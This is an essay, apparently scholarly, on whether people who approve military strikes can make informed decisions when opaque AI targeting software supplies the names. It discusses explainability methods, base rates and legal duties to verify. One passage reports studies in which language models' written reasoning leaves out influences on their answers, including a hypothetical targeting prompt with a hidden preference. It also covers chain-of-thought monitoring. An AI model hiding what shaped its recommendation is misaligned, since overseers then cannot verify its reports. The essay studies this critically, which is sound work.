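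Haque's own standard would forbid the attack, because the evidence suggests that the man is a civilian. As Schmitt and Schauss summarise it, an attacker needs a reasonable belief that the target is a combatant. The evidence for this must clearly outweigh the evidence against it, and must be reliable enough to justify any belief at all. Above that minimum, the certainty required depends on the stakes. A reasonable belief may be enough to attack an insurgent leader when waiting for more evidence is not feasible, but an attack on someone who does minor office work for the group might require near-certainty. In a 2012 seminar with the philosopher Mohamad Al-Hakim, Haque explained that pure balancing ignores the moral difference between killing and letting die. Under his standard, however, ten people in the hypothetical case die three times out of ten because the soldier held back.

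*Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) keeps a minimum threshold but replaces reasonable belief with a preponderance of the evidence, partly because relying on beliefs causes conceptual and practical problems. The difference could matter a great deal for strike approval. A reviewer who clicks through a list without forming a view about anyone on it fails the belief standard, even if every name is correct. Under the evidence standard, whose evidence counts becomes important, because a computer may store strong evidence that the reviewer never opened.

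Neither version obviously requires understanding, since people often form justified beliefs on the word of others. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), the philosopher Alison Hills argues that relying on such testimony is not good enough for moral questions. She distinguishes knowing that an act is wrong from understanding why it is. People who understand why can explain the reason in their own words and work out the answer in a similar case with slightly different facts. Someone who has only taken a wise friend's word for it may be unable to do either.

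Hills's argument is about moral claims, so it is not an objection to believing a spy who reports that a warehouse holds rockets. It is a stronger objection to an officer accepting somebody else's verdict that an attack is justified. Many algorithmic outputs mix factual and moral claims. For example, the label "member of the opposing force" makes a factual claim about a person, but it also depends on the value judgement behind the threshold for applying it.

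Purves, Jenkins and Strawser reach a related conclusion about autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). They imagine a racist who enlists so that he can kill people he hates, but kills only legitimate targets. Something still seems wrong with what he does, because he acts for the wrong reasons. They argue that a machine cannot act for the right reasons either, because it does not act for reasons at all.

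Reviewers can act for reasons, so the argument does not directly apply to decision support. It would still apply to a reviewer who approves a name because it is on the list and the shift is nearly over, since that reviewer's decision isn't based on the facts that might justify the attack. But a reviewer who approves an attack because the target is moving rocket launchers acts for the right reason, even if software supplied that fact. A reviewer therefore needs some level 3 information, but no level 4 information, to act for the right reason.

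A strong objection to valuing a reviewer's understanding for its own sake is that the people under attack gain nothing from it. A civilian would presumably prefer an ignorant reviewer who is wrong 1% of the time to a thoughtful one who is wrong 10% of the time. The example of the racist soldier does not answer this objection.

Understanding why a target was chosen also has a practical use, however. Article 57(2)(b) requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection. A reviewer who knows that the community centre is a target because men are loading launchers there can see on the drone video that the trucks have left, while one who knows only that the building is on a list would not know what to look for. Here, the ability Hills describes, to reach the right answer when the facts change slightly, can prevent a mistake.

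### Four people deciding whether to attack

A soldier at a checkpoint who sees a man aim a rifle at him has level 3 information from his own eyes. He lacks level 4 information, because he could not explain how his brain recognized a rifle from a pattern of light. Nobody would call his decision to shoot uninformed for that reason, so level 4 information cannot be a general requirement.

A defender of level 4 can reply that the soldier has an equivalent safeguard, because he knows that he sees badly at dusk and that a broom handle can look like a barrel, and he can look again. A reviewer may not know when an image classifier tends to fail, and it may fail on pictures that look clear to a person. This is a good point, but it shows only that a reviewer needs to know when to distrust the source. Testing might provide that knowledge even if no one can follow the calculation.

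The soldier's case is also easier than most because the man is aiming at him. Schmitt and Schauss mention an armed man walking towards an insurgent camp. He may belong to the group, or he may carry a weapon because the area is lawless. Seeing his rifle provides level 3 information, but it may not provide enough for an informed decision.

An officer may rely on a spy without being allowed to know the spy's sources. Suppose the spy reports that men are assembling rockets in a workshop behind a bakery and will move them on Thursday night. The officer knows how reliable the spy has been (level 2) and has particular claims about the target (level 3), but does not know how the spy found out (level 4). Most people would accept that such a report can inform a decision. The officer can send a drone on Thursday night to see whether anyone moves anything, and can weigh the value of a strike against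 the risk to the bakery's customers.

If the sources are secret, the officer cannot know whether the whole story came from a rival of the workshop's owner. A second spy who repeated it could be relying on the same man. The officer should demand more confirmation without dismissing every such report as useless.

In the third case, an officer opens a sealed note that contains only the words "lawful target" and a set of coordinates. The author is a military lawyer who has never been wrong. The officer has an output and the lawyer's excellent record, but no evidence about the target. Although it may be reasonable to believe the note, the officer could not say what is at the coordinates, would not notice if it had changed since the lawyer wrote the note, and could not tell whether this is the lawyer's first mistake. If there is time to telephone the lawyer, the verification rule seems to require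 the call.

Yet armies routinely rely on people who don't know the grounds for an attack. A pilot may bomb coordinates without having seen the intelligence behind them. People accept this because somebody else in the chain knows the grounds, and the treaty places the duty to verify on those who plan or decide upon an attack, who may be several people. The grounds premise is therefore more plausible as a requirement on the group than on the last person to act. Somebody who can stop the attack has to know the grounds, but not everyone who takes part does. The lawyer who wrote the note knew them, but if an opaque program had written it, there might be nobody who did.

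The last officer receives a name and a score of 0.92 but does not know what the score means. It could mean that 92 of every 100 people with this score turned out to be fighters, or it could be just a position on the program's internal scale. Only testing can show which is true, so the score alone gives the officer no more than level 1.

Suppose testing confirms the first meaning. The officer now has level 2 information, and the remaining 8% doubt would rule out an attack under the Dutch rule but perhaps not under the British one. The officer still knows nothing specific about the man, including whether he has surrendered or is at home with his children. A good enough track record might make up for the missing evidence of his status, but it could not make up for the missing facts about his surroundings.

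### What the grounds premise can fairly claim

The premise is too strict if everyone who approves a strike must reach level 4, since the soldier at the checkpoint would fail, and too weak if a bare output is enough. The most defensible version probably requires level 3, meaning that before an army attacks a particular person or building, someone with the power to stop the attack must know the current facts that make the target lawful and who else the attack is likely to harm. The verification and proportionality rules support this requirement, as does the practical need to notice when a target has changed.

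This version needs two qualifications. Level 3 may take only a glance when the target is a tank or a warship, because these are targets by their nature. And the law requires only feasible verification, so a crew with seconds to respond to an incoming missile may have to act on much less. Neither qualification does much to justify less scrutiny when the target is a man at home whom a program placed on a list days earlier.

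Whether reviewers need level 4 remains in dispute, mainly because they cannot interpret some evidence for themselves. A reviewer who reads that Christo visited a base three times can judge what that suggests, but one who receives 40,000 phone records and a score would not know which calls matter or why. The second reviewer may need some of level 4, at least an account of which records produced the score, before the records can count as level 3 information.

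## What opacity hides and what explanations can reveal

The opacity premise is that an opaque system gives a conclusion without the grounds for it. Whether this is true depends on why the system is opaque and on what the reviewer can examine besides the output.

### Secrecy, lack of training and complexity

In *How the Machine Thinks* (2016), the technology scholar Jenna Burrell distinguishes three forms of opacity. A company or state may keep an algorithm secret, its users may lack the training to understand it, or nobody may be able to follow it because of how machine learning works and the scale at which it has to run to be useful. Burrell attributes the third form to a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over very many variables and "the demands of human-scale reasoning", in a passage that *Data over dialogue* (2025) quotes.

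Different forms of opacity need different remedies, a point *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) takes from Burrell. People often treat them as one problem, as the blog *Philosophical Disquisitions* (2016) admitted to having done. An army can demand the code and test results from its supplier and train its analysts, but neither step helps much with a large neural network. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that researchers with full access to a network's learning process still do not understand it.

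Wood and Rebera also distinguish opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A system is opaque in practice if it has so many parts that a competent person would need more time to follow it than anyone has. It is opaque in principle if no amount of time would be enough, for instance because its internal layers don't correspond to anything people can identify, or because it rewrites its own program while running. They think virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways.

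A reviewer with three minutes faces much the same obstacle whether a system is opaque in principle or only in practice. The distinction matters more for the strong claim that no opaque output can ever inform a decision to kill, because only opacity in principle can support that claim.

### The same file scored in two ways

Suppose Christo's score of seven came from a formula with five factors. The weights below are invented, but the record comes from his file.

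| What the formula counts | Christo's record | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to members of the opposing force in two weeks | 6 | 0.5 per call | 3.0 |
| Camera sightings near a base | 3 | 0.5 per sighting | 1.5 |
| Posts that may endorse the force | 2 | 0.5 per post | 1.0 |
| Facebook connections who belong to it | 30% | 0.03 per percentage point | 0.9 |
| Instagram followers who belong to it | 20% | 0.03 per percentage point | 0.6 |
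| Total | | | 7.0 |

An analyst can redo this sum in a minute. If one of the posts was a joke, the score falls to 6.5, below the threshold of seven, and Christo drops off the list. The same happens if one call was a wrong number. The analyst might also object to the last factor, since people do not choose who follows them on Instagram. Without it, Christo would score 6.4.

The five-factor formula may still be a poor guide to who is a fighter, since a baker who delivers bread to the base would also get points for calls and sightings. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) cites the philosopher Emily Sullivan, who attributes limits on understanding to "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting a model to what it is supposed to represent, rather than to complexity itself. The formula has a great deal of link uncertainty even though it is completely transparent.

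Suppose the army instead feeds its records to a deep neural network, a program made of layers of simple calculating units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total to the next layer, often replacing negative totals with zero. The last layer produces the score. A training program, rather than the developers, sets the weights by adjusting them little by little until the scores match a set of labelled examples.

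If the network takes in 10,000 numbers about each resident and its first layer has 1,000 units, that layer alone has 10 million weights. An analyst who checked one multiplication per second without stopping would need about 116 days for that layer. After checking the whole calculation, the analyst would have the number seven again and would understand no better why the network produced it.

The network also does not add a fixed number of points for each call. One more call might raise a man's score if cameras have seen him near the base and lower it if they have not. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) notes that models with very many variables are often not smooth enough for people to predict, and that their results can jump or change direction unexpectedly. The largest models represent billions or trillions of relations between variables.

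Armies accept this because they expect a network to perform better. They have good reason to expect that with images, since nobody can write rules that pick out a truck in any photograph, but less reason with records that already come as counts and categories. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) reports that explainable models may often perform only slightly worse. It also warns against accepting claims that opacity is unavoidable without scrutiny, because opacity can help decision-makers avoid accountability. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2019) argues that simple models often match complex ones when the inputs are already meaningful. An army that scores people on calls and sightings would have to compare both kinds of model on its own records before it could claim to need the network.

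### Evidence that an opaque output can lead to

An opaque system hides how it gets from evidence to output (level 4), but it may still lead the reviewer to the evidence about the target (level 3). In Wood and Rebera's example of the unarmed person flagged as a threat, the system was opaque, but the video gave the reviewer that evidence.

Medicine has a similar arrangement. *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (Robbins, 2019) describes an opaque program that classifies photographs of moles as malignant or harmless. If it labels a mole malignant, the patient has a biopsy, which examines the tissue and does not depend on the program. Robbins sees no need to explain the program's labels, since dermatologists also find it hard to say what a malignant mole looks like.

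Anyone who watches the video can see whether a man is carrying a rifle, but no single phone record shows that a man is a fighter. Suppose a network bases its score on 40,000 phone records, each with a time, a length, two numbers and a mast location. The reviewer can open all of them, but even if all of them are genuine, reading them will not show whether the man is a fighter. The network has found some pattern across the records, and only its training examples connect that pattern with fighting, so the reviewer has the records and the score but lacks the grounds for the score.

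The army could treat such a score as a reason to investigate, as the doctor treats the label on the mole, and send a drone or question an informant before deciding anything. The score would still be opaque, but that would matter less because the decision would rest on other evidence. Opacity matters most when the score goes straight to someone who approves strikes.

Even as a prompt for further surveillance, an unexplained score of seven has the drawback that it does not indicate what evidence would count against it. By contrast, a spy who reports rockets in a workshop tells the officer what to look for, and an empty workshop would count against the report. Analysts who have a suspicion but no specific claim to test may fit whatever they see to the suspicion, as the coalition did with the unarmed men who opened a gate in Mosul. A partial explanation of the score, such as "mainly calls to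 this one number", would give them something to check.

### Whether the law of war rules out opaque systems

The legal scholars Kwik and van Engers argue in *Algorithmic fog of war* that using fully opaque AI in weapons is inconsistent with the law of war. They mean systems that offer no interpretability at all. They accept that opacity comes in degrees. Some black boxes allow at least a rough ranking of which inputs mattered most.

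No treaty rule mentions opacity, so legal objections to it depend on duties that require foresight. Before a state adopts a weapon, it has to establish that the weapon can distinguish military targets from civilian ones. The Yugoslav tribunal regarded the M-87 Orkan rocket as indiscriminate because its users could not direct it at specific targets in Zagreb. Testers can estimate how reliable an opaque system is, but they cannot list every situation in which it will fail, and the data it receives in battle may differ greatly from its training data.

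Before using the weapon, a commander has to predict the harm to civilians, which requires knowing how the system will react to the particular street, the bystanders and whatever the enemy does to confuse it. If something goes wrong, the state must find the cause, prevent a repetition and prosecute the most serious violations. With an opaque system, investigators may find no cause, and the user can claim that nobody could have foreseen the result. Kwik and van Engers warn that opacity could protect users and designers by keeping them ignorant.

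They state the conclusion more firmly in some places than in others. At one point they write only that "an argument could be made" that states cannot use such systems while fully respecting the law. They also concede that the law has never required a perfectly accurate weapon.

Their article is about machines that act physically and excludes digital systems that support decisions, which affects how far its argument applies to them. When software only recommends, a person reviews its output before an attack, so the army can tolerate more surprising outputs, provided the reviewer has some way to spot them. The duty to investigate afterwards applies almost unchanged, because someone will still need to find out how a civilian came to be on the list.

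Kwik and van Engers also do not ask the commander to follow the calculation. They consider it unrealistic to expect an audit of the software when lives are at stake, and suggest that it would probably be enough to understand how changes in the inputs affect the system's behaviour. As an example of what can go wrong without this understanding, they cite the Patriot system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Its developers had paid too little attention to finding its weaknesses, so the operators did not know about them, which is a failure to provide level 2 information. The legal argument therefore supports thorough testing and clear instructions to users more than requiring every reviewer to reach level 4.

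### How software produces an explanation

Explainable AI became a large research field after the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began a programme on it in 2016. *Managing Expectations* (Mohan, 2022) divides the field's methods into two groups. Some developers build a model simple enough to follow, like the five-factor formula. Others keep the opaque model and add a separate method that produces an account of its outputs. Four of these added methods are relevant to a reviewer.

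A saliency map shows which parts of an image affected the label an algorithm gave it. In a common version, software calculates how much a slight change in each pixel's brightness would change the algorithm's score for "truck", then colours the pixels with the largest effect. A reviewer would hope to see the colour on the wheels and cargo bed, not the road.

Feature attribution divides a score among the inputs. One widely used method relies on Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing out the gains from cooperation. Suppose a network gives a score of 2 to a man with none of Christo's calls or camera sightings, 3 to a man with only the calls or only the sightings, and 7 to a man with both. Adding the calls first raises the score by 1, and adding them after the sightings raises it by 4. The calls receive the average, 2.5, and so do the sightings. Together they account for the rise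 from 2 to 7.

This is a fair way to divide the credit, but it can mislead an analyst. Christo would score 3 if the cameras had mistaken another man for him, but someone who sees "sightings: 2.5" may conclude that he would score 4.5. The averaging hides the most important fact, which is that neither clue adds much to the score without the other.

A counterfactual explanation would avoid this mistake. It gives a change to the input that would have changed the result, such as "without the camera sightings, the score would have been 3". Anyone can test this by running the program again. But many such changes usually exist, and in this case removing the calls would have had the same effect. Mohan reports a concern among experts that each explanation hides other possible ones. A correct explanation of the score also doesn't show whether the score describes the man accurately.

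Large language models can explain their answers in ordinary prose. A model may write out steps before its answer, called a chain of thought, or give a reason afterwards if a user asks. It generates both as it generates any other text. The steps can influence the answer, because the model takes its own earlier words as input, but a reason given afterwards cannot have influenced it.

### Whether the explanations are true

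Researchers call an explanation faithful if it correctly describes what determined the output. An explanation can be convincing without being faithful.

In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, Wood (2024) retells Rudin's example of a program that analysed a photograph of a dog. One heat map showed which parts of the picture counted as evidence that the animal was a Siberian husky, and another showed which parts counted as evidence that it was a transverse flute. The two maps looked very similar. Such maps show where the relevant pixels are, but not how the program used them. A reviewer who saw only the husky map would probably have felt reassured that the program was using the right parts of the picture, even though much the same parts also counted as evidence for a flute.

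In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) found a more general problem. They replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers, which destroyed everything it had learned, and produced the maps again. The maps from some methods changed, as they should, but those from others stayed much the same, so these methods' maps could not have revealed much about what the network had learned.

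Rudin also argues that an explanation added to a model must sometimes be wrong. If it matched the model in every case, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches in nine cases out of ten is wrong in the tenth, and the user cannot tell which case that is. She therefore recommends models that people can understand directly. Her argument is strongest against explanations that use a simple model to approximate a complex one. It is weaker against counterfactual explanations, which can be exactly true of one case without reproducing the whole model.

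In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested whether language models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They inserted hints at the answer into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and the figures may not hold for later ones. In strike approval, the hint could be a line in the prompt about which target the commander favours. The written case for the attack might then discuss satellite images and never mention that line.

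Interpretability researchers study a model's internal calculations to avoid relying on its own account of how it reached an answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one. The paper reports that the technique gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. Such research is progress on level 4, but it is specialist work that no analyst could do during a shift.

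Stated reasoning still has some use. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., 2025) found that checking models' written reasoning caught misbehaviour better than checking only their actions and final answers. Such monitoring can help an organisation that examines thousands of outputs and can tolerate missing some problems. It helps a reviewer less, because the reviewer has to judge a single recommendation and can't tell from it whether the stated reasoning left out an influence.

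People also give false accounts of their own reasons, and Kovite (2019) uses this in *I, Black Box* to defend explainable AI. In one experiment, students who had memorised the word pair "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as others to name Tide when asked for a laundry detergent. When asked why, they mentioned the box or their mother's habits, and nobody mentioned the word pair. In another, people chose the more attractive of two photographs, and the researcher sometimes secretly swapped them. Participants noticed only a quarter of the swaps, and those who missed them explained a choice they had not made. Kovite hopes that well-designed software will explain its decisions more accurately than people do, which would make its mistakes easier to correct.

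The addition example suggests that language models share the weakness, since the model gave a textbook answer much as the students talked about the box. But the comparison with people is less damaging to human decisions than it seems. An officer can report that cameras showed a man carrying launch tubes without having accurate insight into their own mind, and someone else can look at the footage.

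One of Kovite's cases shows that people can give useless explanations too. During the 2015 attack on the hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, an airman asked whether the people outside the building might be civilians. The person on the ground replied that the Taliban controlled the compound and that the nine people there were therefore hostile. The crew could follow this reasoning, but it repeated the mistaken identification of the building and gave them no evidence about the nine people.

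### Whether explanations help people reject wrong outputs

An explanation could help a reviewer even if it misrepresents how the software reached its result, and an accurate explanation could make no difference. Experiments on users can therefore test whether explanations help, which studies of the software cannot.

Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, gave people an AI assistant that was about as accurate as they were. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive in two tasks and answered logic questions from the US law school admission test in a third. Some saw the assistant's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as the words that had most influenced the answer. The assistant improved people's results, but explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the assistant's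 answer whether it was right or wrong.

That is a bad sign for strike approval, where a reviewer's main job is to reject wrong outputs. The participants were not trained analysts, and nobody's life depended on their answers. But it is easy to imagine the same pattern in a targeting cell, because a list of reasons makes any recommendation look more carefully considered.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested ways to make people think before accepting a program's suggestion. The 199 participants chose ingredient swaps to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Some saw the program's suggestion with a simple explanation. Others had to make their own choice first, wait for the suggestion, or ask to see it. These obstacles reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with the simple explanations, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance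 the most.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues ran experiments in which 731 people looked for the exits of mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the explanation took less effort than solving the maze. Higher pay for correct answers also made a difference, so people seemed to weigh the effort of checking against what they could gain from it.

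This result fits the difference between the video and the phone records. A reviewer can easily check a box drawn around an object in a video by looking at whether the object is a rifle or a broom. A statement that 300 of the 40,000 phone records contributed most to a score is harder to check, and the reviewer may not know what would count as a mistake. But if the explanation names a single number that Christo called every night, an analyst can find out whose number it is. An incomplete explanation of the calculation can therefore still help a reviewer if it leads to evidence the reviewer can inspect independently. Reviewers may not have time to do this, and Mohan notes that in DARPA's own projects, the mental effort of interpreting explanations could make users perform worse.

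### Wood's case that explanations mainly serve designers

Wood, who wrote the paper on practical judgement with Rebera, argues that explanations are valuable in the laboratory but much less so in combat. Many autonomous weapons in use today contain little or no AI, so there is nothing opaque to explain. A missile that homes in on radar signals, for example, follows a clear rule. For opaque systems, explanations help engineers find and fix the causes of mistakes, but the person using the system mostly needs to know when they can rely on it.

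Mohan describes a program that seemed to recognise horses but was recognising the copyright tags on the horse pictures in its data. Engineers can discover such a flaw by looking at heat maps for many pictures and noticing that the colour keeps falling on the tag. They can then remove the tags and train the program again. A reviewer with one picture and one minute would be much less likely to notice the flaw.

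Wood worries mainly that explanations in the field will create false confidence. A short explanation leaves out most of the factors that affected the output, while a complete one would take too long to read and might require training in computer science. If the system has usually been right, users may treat its explanations as justifications and stop examining them. Commanders may also assume that anyone who has used one explainable system can operate another, and so neglect the familiarity with a particular system that Wood compares to a handler's knowledge of a dog. At worst, explainability becomes a "check box" that allows an army to deploy a system that nobody can use responsibly.

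Wood cites Iran Air Flight 655 to show that opacity is often not the problem. In 1988 the crew of the US warship *Vincennes* mistook the airliner for an Iranian fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Nothing about the ship's combat system was beyond human understanding. Wood blames overconfidence in the system and poor cooperation between the people involved, and thinks better communication would have prevented the attack.

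This case shows that removing opacity is not sufficient for a good decision, but it does not show that explanations would be worthless where opacity is the problem. Wood mostly has in mind systems that identify objects such as aircraft and vehicles, which a person may be able to recognise independently. There is a stronger argument for explanations where the output is a judgement about whether someone belongs to a group. A line reading "this post contributed most" could have helped the analyst who reviewed Christo, because the post might have turned out to be a song lyric.

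Wood also assumes that armies act in good faith and set their systems to avoid false positives, even if that means missing some real targets. Engineers' access to explanations will not restrain an army that sets a low threshold to produce more names. If the system stored an explanation with each name, investigators could later ask why a commander had accepted that name. That is a reason to record explanations even if they help the reviewer little at the time.

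### Robbins's dilemma

Robbins makes a more fundamental objection and calls the problem a catch-22. An explanation helps to justify a decision only if a person can tell whether its reasons are good. If people already know which reasons are good, they can write them into an ordinary program and do not need machine learning. If they do not know, the explanation cannot help them decide whether to accept the result.

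In one example, an explainable system rejects a bank loan applicant because of their neighbourhood and because they are short. A bank employee can see that these are bad reasons, but only because the employee already knows that income and debt are relevant and height is not. The bank could therefore have written a formula using income and debt from the start. The bank also could not justify the rejection by saying that the system is usually right. Robbins compares this to explaining why a surgeon left a sponge inside a patient by saying that she is the best surgeon in the world, which doesn't tell the nurse why she left this sponge in this patient.

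The dilemma is a strong objection to scores of group membership. If the army knows that calls to commanders and visits to a base are good evidence, it can put them in a formula like the one in the table. If the network's explanation is that a man tops up his phone on Thursdays, the reviewer cannot tell whether that is a reason to attack him. Robbins allows that an unfamiliar factor may be a discovery, and suggests testing it and then adding it to the ordinary program. A hospital can test whether eye colour predicts a disease by following its patients, but an army may never find out whether many of the people it scored were fighters.

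The dilemma is much less convincing for images, because people can know which facts are good reasons without being able to write rules that detect them. Everyone knows that a rocket launcher in a man's hands is relevant, but nobody can write a rule that finds launchers in blurred video. Machine learning finds possible launchers, and the reviewer judges whether the object is a launcher and whether it matters.

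People can also recognise a good reason without having listed it beforehand. Wood and Rebera argue that practical judgement cannot be reduced to rules, and that experienced soldiers notice what matters without applying a formula. An analyst who learns that a man's visits to a base coincide with its bread deliveries would see that this counts in his favour, even if no one had listed bread deliveries as a reason. A reviewer without a complete list of good reasons may still know some bad ones, and would have grounds to reject a recommendation if the explanation gave attendance at a particular place of worship as the main factor.

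Robbins proposes using machine learning only for steps that do not require an explanation, as with the photographs of moles. This seems right for a score drawn from phone records, which could start an investigation but should not justify a strike. Those steps still need testing, however. The mole program performs poorly on patients with dark skin, and Robbins notes that skin colour is not one of the factors it uses, so an explanation of a single result would not have revealed the problem. Doctors could find it only by comparing results across groups of patients. Similarly, an army would learn that its translation software misreads a local dialect by testing it on speakers of that dialect.

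## Whether a known error rate can replace understanding

Some opponents of the argument think level 2 information is enough. They believe a reviewer who knows how often a system is right in similar conditions can make an informed decision to attack, even without evidence about this particular target or any idea how the system reached its result.

People often rely on things that they know work but cannot explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone understood how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium steadies people's moods. They had good reason to use both drugs because patients improved. A convincing theory can also mislead. Surgeons used to remove as much breast tissue as possible from cancer patients because they believed this made the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that it did not. If testing is a better guide than theory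 in medicine, a well-tested opaque program could also be a better guide than a readable formula that nobody has tested.

### Believing a result and acting on it

The philosophical version of this reply is reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman set out in 1979. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. The believer doesn't have to be able to describe the process, just as the soldier at the checkpoint could not explain how he recognised a rifle.

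Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the theory to medical software. They imagine an opaque program that calculates chemotherapy doses, and argue that staff are justified in trusting a dose if the program is reliable. Evidence of its reliability can come from comparing its results with known solutions and experimental data, checking whether a result depends on some quirk of the model, looking at how the program has performed in earlier use, and asking experts to judge it. Durán and Jongsma think that adding a second program to explain the first only moves the problem, because the doctor then needs a reason to trust the explanation.

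But their conclusion is narrower than the reply needs. They hold that reliability justifies believing a result but is not enough to justify acting on it. In one of their examples, an algorithm predicts that a premature baby is at increased risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups believe the prediction and put the baby's safety first, but they still have to decide what to do.

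The same applies to a strike. Even if a score were certainly right about Christo, it would not settle whether attacking him today is worth the danger to his neighbours.

Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, reply that belief and action are hard to separate. A program that seems only to report a diagnosis may contain assumptions about what a normal body is. One that recommends chemotherapy may reflect a view about how much pain is worth enduring for a longer life, and neither doctor nor patient can find that view if the program is opaque. A program that recommends bombing a target would similarly depend on some view of how many civilian deaths the target is worth, and its record of hitting targets would not reveal that view.

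Medicine also differs from military targeting in that patients can refuse treatment and stand to gain from it, which is part of the reason people accept that medicine sometimes goes wrong. A civilian whom software misidentifies as a fighter has no say and gains nothing from the system's successes.

### A missile, a dog and a list of names

The reply to Maoz compares targeting software to a Tomahawk missile. A naval officer need not understand the missile's guidance algorithm but must know its performance, its failure modes and the rules for using it. If armies tested targeting software as thoroughly, the essay argues, an officer could make an informed decision about a known system. It proposes that armies test each component separately, including against an enemy who is trying to disrupt it, and publish the error rates. Each component would have to outperform the people who currently do its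 task.

This is a good proposal for components whose answers testers can look up. One of the essay's examples is a program that only flags reference data older than the last confirmed status of a target. Testers could try it on buildings whose history they know. It might well have flagged the outdated intelligence about the school in Minab.

Testing a missile is also fairly easy, because engineers can measure the distance between the crater and the aim point. They have no comparable way to check whether software has correctly classified a man as a member of an armed group. A missile hits its aim point about as often in a region with many military targets as in one with few, whereas the proportion of correct names on a list depends heavily on how many fighters there are to find.

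Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, prefers an analogy with dogs. Handlers cannot see into a dog's mind, but those who have trained with it learn when it is likely to misbehave. Wood proposes that soldiers see themselves as handlers of opaque systems rather than users. Two Labradors may both fetch successfully, but the one trained for hunting will bolt, while the one trained as a guide dog will look after its owner first. Because a handler needs to know how the animal learned the task, Wood wants handlers to take part in a system's training, try to trick it and stay involved when technicians repair it. The handler also decides when to let the system act and is responsible for what it does.

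Wood's view does not depend on a published error rate. A handler who has spent months with a system may sense that today's conditions are unusual, which an average error rate cannot show. But Wood accepts that a handler may need some technical knowledge as well as familiarity to predict an animal's behavior, and that software fails differently from animals. A fault in networked software can spread to many weapons at once, while a frightened dog makes a single mistake.

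The analogy has a more serious problem when applied to strike approval. A dog handler watches the dog, but an analyst who receives a list sees only names, and a wrong name looks the same as a right one. The analogy seems to fit a drone or robot that works alongside a soldier much better than a program that ranks people by their phone records.

In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the US Supreme Court considered how much a court needs to know about a police dog before accepting its signal as grounds for a search. A dog called Aldo had signalled drugs at the door of Clayton Harris's truck. The officer searched the truck and found ingredients for making methamphetamine, none of which Aldo was trained to detect. After a later stop, Aldo signalled again and the officer found nothing of interest. Florida's highest court had wanted to see records of Aldo's performance in the field. But the Supreme Court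 held that success in a proper training or certification programme can be enough, unless the defendant shows a reason to doubt the dog's reliability.

The judges' reasoning about field records also applies to targeting software. Nobody searches a car when the dog does not alert, so the records omit the drugs it missed. When a search finds nothing, the dog may still have smelled drugs that were there earlier. Controlled tests are more informative because the testers know where the drugs are hidden.

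The case therefore supports the view that people can act on an opaque source with a good test record. But Aldo's signal only justified opening the truck, and the search then showed what was inside. If the dog was wrong, an innocent driver lost some time. When an army attacks someone because of a score, no such search takes place before the person is harmed.

### Screening 100,000 people

In an invented example that is not about Christo's town, an army screens 100,000 people, of whom 2%, or 2,000, are fighters. Its program flags 90% of the fighters and clears 98% of the civilians. The resulting list contains 1,800 fighters and 1,960 civilians, so only 48% of the people on it are fighters. A commander who attacked everyone on the list would kill more civilians than fighters.

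Many people expect a much better result from those figures. Bayes' rule shows where the expectation goes wrong. It gives the probability that someone is a fighter, given that the program has listed them:

P(fighter, given listed) = P(listed, given fighter) × P(fighter) ÷ P(listed)

The last term covers everyone on the list, both fighters and civilians. With the numbers above, the probability is (0.90 × 0.02) ÷ (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.98), or 0.018 ÷ 0.0376, which is about 0.48.

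The program does provide a lot of information, since a fighter is 45 times as likely as a civilian to be listed. But there are 49 civilians for every fighter, so the odds that a listed person is a fighter are only 45 to 49. Statisticians call the fighters' 2% share of the population the base rate. When the base rate is low, a small error rate among the many civilians can put more names on the list than a high success rate among the few fighters.

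A stricter threshold makes the list more accurate. Suppose the program now flags 60% of the fighters and clears 99.9% of the civilians. It lists 1,200 fighters and 98 civilians, so 92% of the people listed are fighters. But it misses 800 fighters instead of 200.

The quality of either list changes with the base rate, even if the program performs exactly as before.

| Fighters among the people screened | Names that are right, looser threshold | Names that are right, stricter threshold |
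|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 2% | 48% | 92% |
| 0.2% | 8% | 55% |

An army that tested the program on prisoners from a battlefield, half of them fighters, might truthfully report that 98% of the people the program flagged were fighters. If the army then used the program at the same threshold to screen a quiet city where one person in 500 was a fighter, more than nine in ten of the people flagged would not be fighters.

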